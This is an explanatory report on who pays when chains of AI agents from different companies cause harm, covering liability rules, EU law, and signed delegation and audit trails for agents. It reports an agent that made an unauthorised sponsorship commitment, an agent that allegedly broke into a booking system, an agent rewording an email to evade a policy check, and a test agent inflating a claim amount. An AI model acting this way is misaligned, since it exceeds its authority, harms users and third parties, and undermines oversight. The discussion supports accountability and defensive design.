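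Under joint and several liability, the clinic can collect the full $100,000 from either solvent company, which can then claim a contribution from the other. They still have to divide the distributor's $50,000. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, an American model statute of 1977, divides an uncollectible share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. Here the ratio is 20 to 30, so the purchasing company takes on two fifths of the missing amount and the carrier three fifths:

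- Purchasing company: $20,000 + (2/5 × $50,000) = $40,000
- Carrier: $30,000 + (3/5 × $50,000) = $60,000

Where the law has no such rule, the result depends on which company the clinic pursues. The purchasing company bears $70,000 if it pays the clinic and can recover only the carrier's own $30,000. The carrier bears $80,000 if it pays first and recovers $20,000.

Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose among these two rules and a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility. If the purchasing company had developed its own agent, it would have to pay the clinic $100,000 unless it could rebut the presumption. After paying, it would seek contribution from the others.

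| Rule | Clinic recovers | Purchasing company bears | Carrier bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Presumption, before contribution | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Presumption, after contribution | $100,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |

With full contribution, each company ends up paying the same amount under the presumption as under joint and several liability. But the clinic would not need to know that the carrier existed. The purchasing company would have to trace the chain, pay the lawyers and prove the carrier's fault, and it would bear the whole loss if it failed. It would therefore have good reason to find out in advance which companies its agent's work might reach.

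The presumption works less well if the purchasing company bought its agent from a start-up. Under Srinivasan's wording, it would then fall on the start-up, which had no part in the order and may have little money. Placing it on the deployer of the orchestrating agent would be simpler, since the clinic already has a contract with that company.

Gabison and Xian also warn that holding only the orchestrator liable gives nobody a reason to improve the agents further down the chain. The prospect of a contribution claim gives the carrier a reason, but it has little effect on a company that expects to be insolvent by the time anyone sues.

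### Whether the rule is fair to solvent companies

The carrier in this example was 30% at fault and bears 60% of the loss, which looks unfair. But somebody has to bear the distributor's share, and under proportionate liability it falls on the clinic, which was not at fault. The purchasing company chose the distributor and could have looked at its accounts. The carrier accepted work from the distributor and could have done the same, though small carriers rarely investigate their customers' finances.

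The complaint is stronger when a company's fault is slight. A large software firm that was 1% at fault could have to pay nearly everything because it was the only defendant with money. Many American states have restricted joint and several liability for this reason. In Texas, for example, a defendant is generally liable for the full amount only if it was more than 50% at fault. None of the three companies passes that threshold, so under the Texas rule the clinic would be back to recovering $50,000.

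Wider liability may also discourage companies from working together. Gabison and Xian expect it to deter some principals from using multi-agent systems, because each additional delegation must bring a benefit greater than its cost, including exposure to liability. Suppose the carrier charges $900 for the trip and one trip in a thousand goes wrong in this way. Its expected cost per trip is $30 under proportionate liability and $60 under joint and several liability. A carrier with a hundred trucks could add the extra $30 to its price, but one with two trucks might not survive a single $60,000 bill, and might refuse work from agents it doesn't know.

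Some of that caution is desirable. If the distributor's agent can offer a low price only because the clinic absorbs the losses, the price is misleading. But a rule that drives out small carriers does harm, and nobody has measured how much harm a similar rule would do if applied to agents.

### Inferring fault from the agents' logs

All these calculations need a finding of fault, and Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a way to reach one from an agent's interaction log. The log is a timestamped record of what the user asked, what the agent produced, which tools it called and what anyone approved. A court would pick out the step that did the harm and check four things:

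- whether a person had set an overall goal;
- whether the logged subgoals and tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step;
- whether the step was within the agent's permissions;
- whether it was high-risk, for instance because it was irreversible or affected outsiders, and went ahead without confirmation.

Yao applies this to the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he couldn't pay, but eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Heyneman had set the goal but had not authorised the sponsorship as a means to it. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, so Heyneman would not normally be liable for its methods. The developer, tool provider or deployer might be liable for letting the agent make such a commitment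 without a spending cap or confirmation. Heyneman might share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to pay.

If the agent had abandoned the goal it was given for a different one, Yao would compare it to an employee on a "frolic", such as a courier who drops his deliveries to visit a friend in another city. The courier, not his employer, is liable for what he does there. Since software can't be liable, Yao holds the developer liable for a design that let the agent depart from its task unchecked.

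The test suits agents that do too much, but in the clinic's case the agents stayed within their permissions and pursued their goals. The log would show no harmful step by the carrier's agent, only that it made a forecast and then took no further action. Yao does want developers to make agents check regularly that their work still matches the user's goals. But the carrier's agent worked for the carrier, whose goal may simply have been to complete the delivery.

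Yao's treatment of missing logs would help the clinic more. If the company that controlled the logging kept incomplete or selective records, a court could infer that the missing records were unfavourable to that company, or require it to prove it was not at fault. The carrier would then gain nothing by losing the forecast. Yao has not tested the framework against court decisions, and mentions chains of agents only as a future setting where the evidence will be more complicated.

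### The roles in the EU AI Act

European legislators have regulated AI partly through duties that apply before anything goes wrong. The AI Act of 2024 divides most of these duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work.

The heaviest duties apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. The provider must manage the risks, document the system, design it so people can oversee it, and check that it complies before it goes on the market. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's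 duties.

Responsibility is harder to divide along a chain of agents. Each provider assesses its own system for its intended purpose, but nobody assesses the combination that an orchestrating agent assembles during a task. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and components, but a provider can't sign an agreement with a supplier that its agent hasn't found yet. Srinivasan observes that when an agent calls another company's tool at run time, responsibility spreads across the deployers and the providers of the models, systems and tools, none of whom sees the whole chain.

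The clinic has a more basic problem, because arranging freight is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The rules for high-risk systems are also still to come, because the AI omnibus, a package of EU amendments, delayed a core part of the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Even where a company breaks the Act, the penalty is a fine, which does not compensate the victim.

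### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) provides compensation for damage caused by defective products. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product, and its definition of a product expressly includes software. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company counts as the manufacturer if it sells an AI agent under its own brand or develops one for its own use, but not if it only uses somebody else's agent.

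Several provisions suit a chain of agents fairly well. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component connected to its product within the manufacturer's control, which includes connections it authorised or consented to. The developer of an agent built to connect with any company's agent has arguably consented to every connection the agent makes, though courts have yet to decide this. A court judging whether a product is defective must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them, and the companies can't remove that right by a contract between themselves.

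The Directive also makes it easier for claimants to get evidence and prove their case. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

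The clinic cannot claim under the Directive, because only natural persons can. A doctor who owned the clinic personally could not recover the cost of the medicine either, because the Directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. It also excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA contrasts the Directive's rules with JPMorgan Chase's announcement in October that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any resulting losses.

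A patient who fell ill after being given the spoiled medicine would be better off. Under the new rules, the patient could sue the developer of the carrier's agent and ask for its test results. The patient would still need to prove, perhaps with the help of a presumption, that an agent that does not report failing refrigeration is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which excluded products launched that day, and the EU corrected it in May. Agents already on the market generally stay under the 1985 rules, so one chain may contain agents under both sets of rules.

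Member states have until 9 December to pass the necessary laws, and many are behind schedule. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps without publishing a draft, and five had made no known progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), while Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. If a country misses the deadline, victims there can't sue a private company under the Directive itself and have to use existing national law. The national laws may also differ. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals set a less demanding test for when proof is too difficult, and that this may conflict with the Directive.

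### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have suited the clinic better. It covered claims based on fault, and businesses could have used it as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances they would also have presumed that a company's fault caused what its AI system did or failed to do. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the claimant would find that link excessively difficult to prove, which the clinic might well have been able to show. The clinic would still have had to prove the fault.

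The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive it. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the Act would not get the clinic its money back.

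### Whether the model's developer should pay

The chain also includes the companies that develop the language models. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that the law on AI agents still has essential gaps in liability, especially for these developers. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wants the law changed to make AI companies answer for how their systems behave.

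Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian incident in which a man wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his agent allegedly broke into the booking system and gave him another customer's place. He hadn't asked for that, and could have done little to prevent it short of not using the agent. The developer could at least have tested how the agent behaved when a class was full. Gabison and Xian argue more generally that users may be unable to recognise a defect in an agent, or to fix one they have found. Calabresi's principle that whoever can avoid a harm at the lowest cost should pay for it supports placing liability on the developer in such cases, but on the deployer when the problem is a badly chosen permission.

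Critics object that this would make a developer the insurer of every use of its model. If all three agents in the clinic's order ran on one company's model, that company might have earned a few dollars from the work at most, and it didn't know that anyone was shipping medicine. Gabison and Xian acknowledge that providers can't anticipate how customers will deploy their products and don't want to take on risks they can't quantify. They would leave much of the allocation to contracts, once courts and legislators have clarified who is liable.

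Liability for defects is narrower than insurance, however. Under the Product Liability Directive, the maker of a component escapes liability if it proves that the fault lay in the design of the product around it. If the carrier's software gave the model no way to raise an alarm, the model's developer would have a good defence. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the judges regard AI as socially useful. Victims would have to prove that the company was negligent in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system. Another law professor, Anat Lior, thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for the companies that host or deploy the models when their choices contribute to the harm.

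The think tank interface cites as a precedent Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from a car's occupant to the manufacturer or software developer once the car is autonomous enough. The analogy works well for the fitness class, where one agent did the harm, but is less helpful for the clinic, whose loss was more like a collision between three cars from different makers.

Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven, argues in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that AI mostly fits traditional law. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he thinks distinctive problems arise only with complex systems and systems that benefit third parties, and that targeted refinements of tort law would deal with them. His argument is persuasive for a chatbot that misquotes a fare. But three companies' agents that find each other at run time are a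 complex system by any ordinary standard, so the clinic's order is probably one of his exceptions.

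## The view that identity and records must come first

Whether the law puts the clinic's loss on one company or on all three, a court has to know what each company's agent did, who authorised it, and which company is responsible for the agent. Some engineers and security researchers argue that no rule about liability can work until these facts are available. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write in *Auditable Agents* that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". They call a system auditable if it keeps enough trustworthy evidence for someone to establish whether it followed the rules and who was responsible if it didn't.

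Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) set three conditions in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. Someone should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, the action should stay within what that person delegated, and the person should be able to contest it afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three.

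For the clinic, this means connecting the truck booking to a particular agent, the agent to the authority it had, and that authority to a company the clinic can sue. If any connection is missing, the clinic could know exactly what went wrong and still have no one to sue.

### Agents that borrow a person's login

Many companies let agents use employees' passwords, so nobody inspecting the records later can tell whether the employee or the agent acted. If a dispatcher at a distributor gives an agent her login and it books a truck, the booking system records that she booked it. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used standard for logging in, considers this practice the most pressing security threat to agent systems today.

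Other agents use API keys, which are long passwords that programs present to each other. A key proves only that whoever used it had a copy. *AI Identity*, a survey of the field by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), reports that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026) acknowledges that this is harder when the agent belongs to a customer. A shop, for example, has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself, and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer if they share a login. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for identifying AI agents, according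 to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Signatures, credentials and narrower permissions

The proposed remedies mostly use well-established cryptography. To make digital signatures, a company generates two mathematically related keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Its software uses the private key to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the exact message. If somebody changes "Friday" to "Monday" in a signed message, the check fails. The company also can't plausibly deny having signed the message, unless someone stole its key. Security engineers call this property non-repudiation.

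Software usually signs a hash, a short fingerprint of a document that changes if any part of the document changes. A company can therefore hold the fingerprint of another company's document without seeing the document, and check later that nobody has altered the document.

A verifiable credential is a signed statement about its holder. For example, a licensing body could sign a statement that the carrier may transport refrigerated medicine. The carrier's agent would show it to the distributor's agent, which could check the signature without contacting the licensing body.

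Scope narrowing, or attenuation, means that whoever passes on authority can pass on less than they have but never more. A manager who may spend $500 can let an assistant spend $100, but not $1,000. Each agent adds signed restrictions to the authority it received, and whoever receives the final request checks all the restrictions.

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues made an early case for identifying agents. They proposed identifiers that would show people they were dealing with an agent, and which one, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues focused on authority. They proposed extending OAuth, the standard that lets someone connect an app to an account without giving the app their password. A person could then issue an agent a signed credential stating whom it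 acts for and within what limits.

### How the Agent Identity Protocol works

OAuth handles a single delegation well, but when the receiving agent delegates again, the next agent may get a new credential with no record of the earlier grants. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol to preserve that record. A file called a token travels with the work, and each agent that passes the work on appends a signed block to the token.

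Prakash gives the example of a person who asks an orchestrating agent to research a topic:

1. The person's system signs the root grant. It permits searching and sending email, sets a budget of $5, allows at most three delegations, and expires after 30 minutes.
2. The orchestrating agent adds a block that names a specialist agent, removes the permission to send email, cuts the budget to $1, and gives the purpose as a query about climate policy. It signs the block with its own key.
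3. The specialist sends the token to a search tool along with its request. The tool's server looks up the public keys, verifies every signature, and checks that each block permits the search and that the token has not expired.
4. The specialist can add a completion record with a fingerprint of the result and the cost, which was three cents. The record is marked as the specialist's own report.

The check in the third step stops permissions from growing. If the orchestrating agent had tried to give the specialist a budget of $10, or permission to delete files, the server would have rejected the token. However, the budget only sets a limit for each token, and the server does not add up what the specialist has already spent, so other software has to do that.

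Every delegation must also state a purpose, and a server must reject a token that leaves the purpose blank. An agent could presumably still meet this requirement with a vague entry such as "miscellaneous".

Prakash tried six kinds of attack a hundred times each, and the protocol rejected every attempt. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. They missed attacks that exceeded the limit on delegations or left out the purpose, because they have no field for either. This part of the comparison therefore mostly confirms that the new protocol has features the old tokens lack. The timing result is more informative. In a test with a real language model, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to a job of about 2.7 seconds. Prakash ran everything on one machine and has not tried the protocol with real users or between companies.

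### The clinic's order with a signed chain

If the clinic's three suppliers had used this protocol, the purchasing company's ordering system would have signed a root grant for up to $100,000. The company's orchestrating agent would have added a block for the distributor's agent. The distributor's agent would then have added a block permitting the carrier's agent to transport one consignment for up to $900. After the delivery, the carrier's agent would have added a completion record.

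The clinic's lawyer could then prove that the distributor's agent gave the job to the carrier's agent, that neither exceeded its permissions, and that nobody had altered the instructions. If the stated purpose was "refrigerated medicine, deadline Friday", the token would prove that exactly those words reached the distributor, but the two companies could verify every signature and still disagree about what "deadline" meant.

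Proof of the wording would still have some value, because a court deciding what each company had reason to know would have the exact words. The companies could also have replaced "deadline" with a field for the latest arrival time at the clinic, but they would have had to agree on that field beforehand.

The token would not include the temperature forecast. The carrier's completion record would contain a fingerprint of the delivery note and the status "completed", and both would be accurate.

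Using the protocol for freight also raises practical problems. Its first version has no working system for cancelling tokens, so Prakash prefers tokens that expire within an hour, but the medicine was on the road over a weekend. The companies would need either longer-lived tokens, which are more dangerous if stolen, or a new token for each stage. The distributor might also prefer not to extend the purchasing company's token. It hires the carrier with its own money, and could sign a separate root grant that the purchasing company never sees. The clinic would then have two valid chains with no signed connection between them.

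### An experiment with an insurance claim

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tests a similar idea on the A2A protocol. In the test, a synthetic healthcare claim passes from a reimbursement client to a patient's agent, then to a hospital's agent, and finally to an insurer's agent, which decides on the payment.

An agent that receives such a claim needs to check that the request came from the agent that appears to have sent it, so each sender signs its own request. A valid signature from the hospital would not show that the patient had authorised the claim, so the receiving agent also needs to check that the patient's side authorised what the request asks for. For this, a protected record travels through the whole chain, listing the maximum amount, the beneficiary, the treatment, the permitted action and the agents involved. The signature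 is still needed because a valid authorisation would not show who was presenting the claim.

Donno and colleagues tested 15 adversarial conditions, including an agent posing as another, an altered request, a changed authorisation, a redirected claim and a reused message. The system rejected 14. It accepted the one in which the researchers gave the hospital's agent an extra permission to approve the reimbursement. The software checked that the right agents appeared in the right order, but did not compare the permissions at each step with those at the step before. The researchers tested this check in isolation and do not claim that an outsider could have exploited the gap in the complete system. Prakash's protocol does compare permissions between steps.

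A separate experiment exposed a weakness that matters more for accountability. The components that created or checked the authorisation record all used the same secret key. The researchers gave the hospital's agent this key and had it raise the maximum amount from €120 to €9,000. The insurer's agent accepted the claim. A shared key can prove that one of its holders wrote a record, but not which one. In a dispute, the insurer would have had what looked like sound evidence that the patient's side had authorised €9,000. If the patient's agent had signed the amount with its own key, the hospital's agent could not have changed it without detection.

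The full set of checks took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, excluding network delays, and increased the message from 513 bytes to 3,870. The experiment also fixed the participants and their order in advance, so it did not test how well the design works when an orchestrating agent finds its partners during the task.

### Signatures from both companies

Under Prakash's protocol, the agent that passes work on signs the delegation, and the recipient signs nothing until it reports completion. The distributor could therefore prove that it had offered the job to the carrier, but the token alone would not prove that the carrier had accepted it. If only the recipient signed, anyone who stole its key could claim that the work had come from any company.

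Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, have both companies sign each handoff. Someone who steals the carrier's key then can't invent a job from the distributor, though two companies that collude can still invent one together. In a test across three Amazon data centres, all 1,000 valid handoff records passed verification. In another test, with a language model and both common agent protocols, the average task took 813 milliseconds with the signed evidence and 771 without it. The sending company's system has to be online to sign, and the handoff fails if that system refuses or doesn't respond.

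Liu and Yu also have the deployer's software sign a fingerprint of each output as it leaves the company. The agent never holds the signing key. The distributor could not then replace its dispatch note with a better one after hearing about the spoiled medicine. If an intruder tricked the agent into sending something harmful, the signature would not prevent it, but it would help an investigator by showing that the company released the output.

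None of this connects a key to a company that a court can order to pay. Prakash's protocol ties long-lived agents to a web domain, but anybody can buy a domain. Liu and Yu assume that a registry admits only genuine deployers, and they acknowledge that their design gives no protection if attackers can register themselves. A company register or a bank could confirm which company is behind a key, as certificate authorities already do for some websites, but someone would have to run the scheme and take responsibility for its mistakes.

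### What an audit trail has to contain

A signed chain of authority shows who was allowed to do what. An investigator needs an audit trail, a dated record protected against alteration, to find out what the agents did. Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to reach and derive five conditions that a usable audit trail must meet.

| Condition | The auditor's question | Evidence in the clinic's case |
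|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The booking, including the date and address |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Failed attempts, retries and approvals before the booking |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | The time of the forecast, and the time and recipient of any warning |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the purchasing company to the carrier's agent |
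| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Protection against later edits by the carrier |

A log can include an action but leave out the details needed to reconstruct it. If the distributor's log shows only that its agent called the booking system at 4:12 p.m., and not which date the agent entered, the log is almost useless for this dispute.

The same action can look innocent or suspicious depending on what came before it. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log held only the final email, a reviewer could not see that the agent might have reworded it to get around the policy.

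For the third condition, they prove that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule. Suppose the carrier requires its agent to warn the customer within an hour of forecasting a cooling failure. If the log has no field for the recipients of messages, nobody can tell from it whether the agent complied, however many temperature readings it contains.

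Omissions are especially hard to establish from a log. The clinic complains that the carrier's agent did nothing, but if the log contains no warning, either the agent sent none or the software failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase of the work, but consider the problem unsolved. The carrier could have its software record every forecast and the decision that followed, including a decision to take no action.

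They grade the integrity of a log in four levels. At the lowest level, anybody with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At the second, the software lets people add entries but not delete or reorder them. At the third, each entry also contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an entry invalidates every later fingerprint. At the highest, the company also signs the entries, and an outsider can verify them without relying on the company's system.

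Even the top level has a weakness when the company that keeps the log is a party to the dispute, because it has the key and could rewrite and re-sign the whole log. It can't do this undetected if it has regularly given somebody else the latest fingerprint.

An investigator also needs records of the decisions people made before the agent started work. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes linking technical records, such as the model's version and settings, to approvals and exceptions and the reasons for them. In its hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank has to search configuration files, software release logs and email threads to find out which version was running and who approved it. At the carrier, an investigator would need to know who decided that the agent could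 not contact customers, which would probably matter more in assigning blame than anything the agent did on Saturday morning.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The best-known logging duty is in Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must be detailed enough for people to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Providers and deployers must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

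The AI omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, delayed these duties, among others. The delay covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, and those sections include the logging rules. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. For high-risk AI embedded in products such as machinery, it is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay partly to a wish to have technical standards ready before companies must comply.

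Freight is not a high-risk use, so the clinic's suppliers would have no duty to log under Article 12 even after 2027. An insurer that uses an agent to price health cover would have that duty, but the Act does not require the insurer and the other companies in a chain to use common reference numbers or give each other access to their logs.

### Standards that are still in progress

NIST began its work in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which lists questions for industry, such as what information is essential to identify an agent. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST published *Back to the Future* in August, and in October Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) set out principles for the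 systems that manage agents' identities. In November NIST was still planning the project to demonstrate the technology.

Several proposals are in draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, so a draft does not imply the IETF's endorsement. Prakash reviewed four of them in the spring. One had only a placeholder for authorisation, and another tied an agent's identity to its owner's but handled only two parties. Liu and Yu cite a further draft, from May, which describes an architecture that records each delegation so that auditors can follow it.

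The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has made more progress on the general building blocks. Version 2.0 of its standard for verifiable credentials became final in 2025, and an updated standard for decentralised identifiers, which let an organisation control its own identifier, reached the candidate stage in March 2026. Liu and Yu regard both as tools for a single step of delegation. A company can use them to prove something about its agent, but they don't specify how to record a chain of delegations.

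OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides software that many companies use to trace requests through their own systems. It has conventions for naming models, agents and tool calls in these traces. If all three suppliers followed these conventions, an investigator would at least know that a field called "agent" meant the same thing in each log.

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten standards, regulations and guidelines for agent identity and found that none covered the whole life of an agent. They judged only one group ready for use, a set of specifications that give a running program a short-lived proof of identity but don't define what the program may do. The A2A protocol left most decisions about identity and authority to other protocols. Companies can therefore verify which program is calling them, but they have no common way to verify the series of permissions behind the call.

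### Why the companies' logs don't join up

Suppose each of the clinic's suppliers kept an excellent log. The purchasing company's log would contain the clinic's order number and the number of the A2A task it opened with the distributor. The carrier's log would contain the number of a second task, which the distributor opened. Only the distributor would have both task numbers. If the distributor became insolvent, or deleted its logs after 30 days, nobody could connect the order to the truck by looking up a number.

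A common trace number would help connect the organisations' records. W3C has a standard for passing one from system to system, and OpenTelemetry supports it. But the standard lets a company replace the number when a request enters its network, which breaks the connection, although it is sensible for security. The number is also unsigned, so it is better suited to finding software faults than to proving anything in a dispute.

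The logs may also give different times for the same event. If a truck leaves California at 5 p.m. on a Friday in winter, a log in universal time gives its departure as 1 a.m. on Saturday, so a truck that met a Friday deadline could appear to have missed it. The carrier might also record departure when the truck passes the gate, and the distributor when staff close the doors.

Ojewale and colleagues propose shared identifiers and event formats that companies can adopt in their own systems. An investigator could then assemble a common history even if each company disclosed only part of its log. Otsuka and colleagues found that commercial identity products use incompatible credentials and different rules for delegation, which makes such a history harder to assemble.

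Technical compatibility would not give the clinic a right to see the carrier's log, since the clinic has no contract with the carrier. The purchasing company could require the distributor to keep records for two years, disclose the relevant ones within a week of a complaint, and impose the same terms on anyone it hires. These terms would cover the clinic's suppliers, who had contracts before the order arrived. Such terms are much harder to arrange for agents that meet for the first time during a task, unless they have already accepted the same rules.

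### Trade secrets, personal data and cost

Companies have good reasons to keep their logs private. In Prakash's protocol, anyone who verifies a token reads all its blocks, so the carrier would learn that the order was worth up to $100,000 and might conclude that $900 was too little to ask. The purchasing company would learn what the distributor pays for transport.

As a partial solution, the carrier could send the distributor a fingerprint of its log every hour and keep the log itself private. If a dispute arose, the carrier would show the relevant entries to a court or an independent expert, who could check them against the fingerprints. The distributor would learn nothing about the carrier's other customers, and the carrier could not remove the forecast without being detected. The carrier could still refuse to show the entries, so somebody would need the power to order disclosure.

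Personal data is a harder problem, particularly in a case like the reimbursement claim, where the record passed between the companies concerns a patient's treatment. European data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it, but a good audit trail is detailed and hard to delete from. Engineers can store the personal details separately, put only a digital fingerprint of them in the permanent log, and later delete the details. The fingerprint may still count as personal data, though, if somebody can link it to the patient. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how companies may collect and keep evidence, which means accepting that some questions will have no answer.

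The computing and storage required are a weak objection. A distributor whose agent makes 2,000 handoffs a day would generate less than 8 megabytes of signed messages, at 3,870 bytes per message. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds when software checked each action beforehand and kept a protected record. Complete execution traces take more space, but storage is cheap.

Administration is the larger expense. Someone has to issue and replace agents' keys, cancel stolen ones, and persuade suppliers to do the same. Donno and colleagues left all of this out of their experiment, and Liu and Yu's prototype has no commercially usable procedure for replacing keys. A large distributor can give the job to its security department, but a carrier with two trucks would have to buy the service, and its customers would probably end up paying for it.

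### True signatures on false statements

A signature proves that the holder of a key made a statement, but the statement can still be false. If the carrier's agent signs a record that the medicine arrived at four degrees, the clinic can prove that the agent reported this, even though the medicine may have arrived warm.

Prakash allows for this by distinguishing three levels of trust in a completion record. The weakest is the agent's own report. The next is a report that the delegating party has also checked and signed, and the strongest is one that an independent party has verified. The first version of the protocol requires neither kind of check. For the medicine, the distributor could put a sealed temperature recorder in the crate, and the clinic could read it before signing for the delivery. That reading would be better evidence than any statement from the carrier's agent. No instrument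 can check a research report or legal summary in this way, so somebody competent has to read it.

A signed false statement is still more useful to the victim than an unsigned one, because the carrier could not deny having made it. A false report of four degrees might support a claim for misrepresentation as well as negligence. But someone must first discover that the statement is false, and how accurately auditors can locate faults from such records is a separate question.

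The claim that identity and records must come before liability is harder to defend than the claim that they are useful. Jake Moffatt won his case against Air Canada with a copy of the chatbot's answer and no cryptography. Courts can also draw conclusions from missing evidence, as Yao proposes for companies that keep incomplete logs. In some industries, liability may have to come first. A carrier, for example, has little reason to keep a record of its agent ignoring a forecast until losing that record would cost it money.

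Much also depends on how well the parties know each other. All the companies that handled the clinic's order could be found through their contracts, and the clinic mainly lacked an agreed meaning for "deadline" and access to the carrier's log. But a shop that loses $40 to an agent it has never dealt with can't make a claim under any liability rule until it finds out whose agent it was.

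## The view that organisations need shared rules and someone to run them

Supporters of this view want companies to agree on rules before their agents work together, and to put somebody in charge of running them. Most of the measures that would have saved the clinic's medicine had to be in place before the order arrived. The three companies needed a shared definition of "deadline", a rule that whoever forecasts a cooling failure must warn the customer, and a way to trace an order across their logs. No company could have introduced these alone, and a court can only deal with their absence afterwards.

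### What a shared framework contains

Reid and colleagues divide a shared framework into two layers. The agreement layer is a contract among all the participating organisations. It covers what each organisation must do, how it may configure its agents, who is liable for what, and how to settle disputes. The infrastructure layer is the technology they share, such as message formats, an identity system, a common log and monitoring. It can also include circuit breakers, which automatically slow or stop the agents when a measurement passes a limit.

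A trade association might draft a standard agreement for the clinic's suppliers. Or the purchasing company could run an ordering platform and admit only distributors and carriers that accept its terms.

Who can apply a control depends on the failure:

| Failure | What one company can do alone | What the agreement can require | What the infrastructure's operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies read a word differently | Use structured messages | A shared vocabulary and a rule for disputes | Reject messages in the wrong format |
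| An agent makes an unauthorised deal | Have a person approve large deals | Definitions of terms such as "place order" | Have both sides confirm the terms; add a cooling-off period |
| Nobody can trace an error between companies | Keep and sign its own log | Access to relevant records | Run a shared identity system and log |
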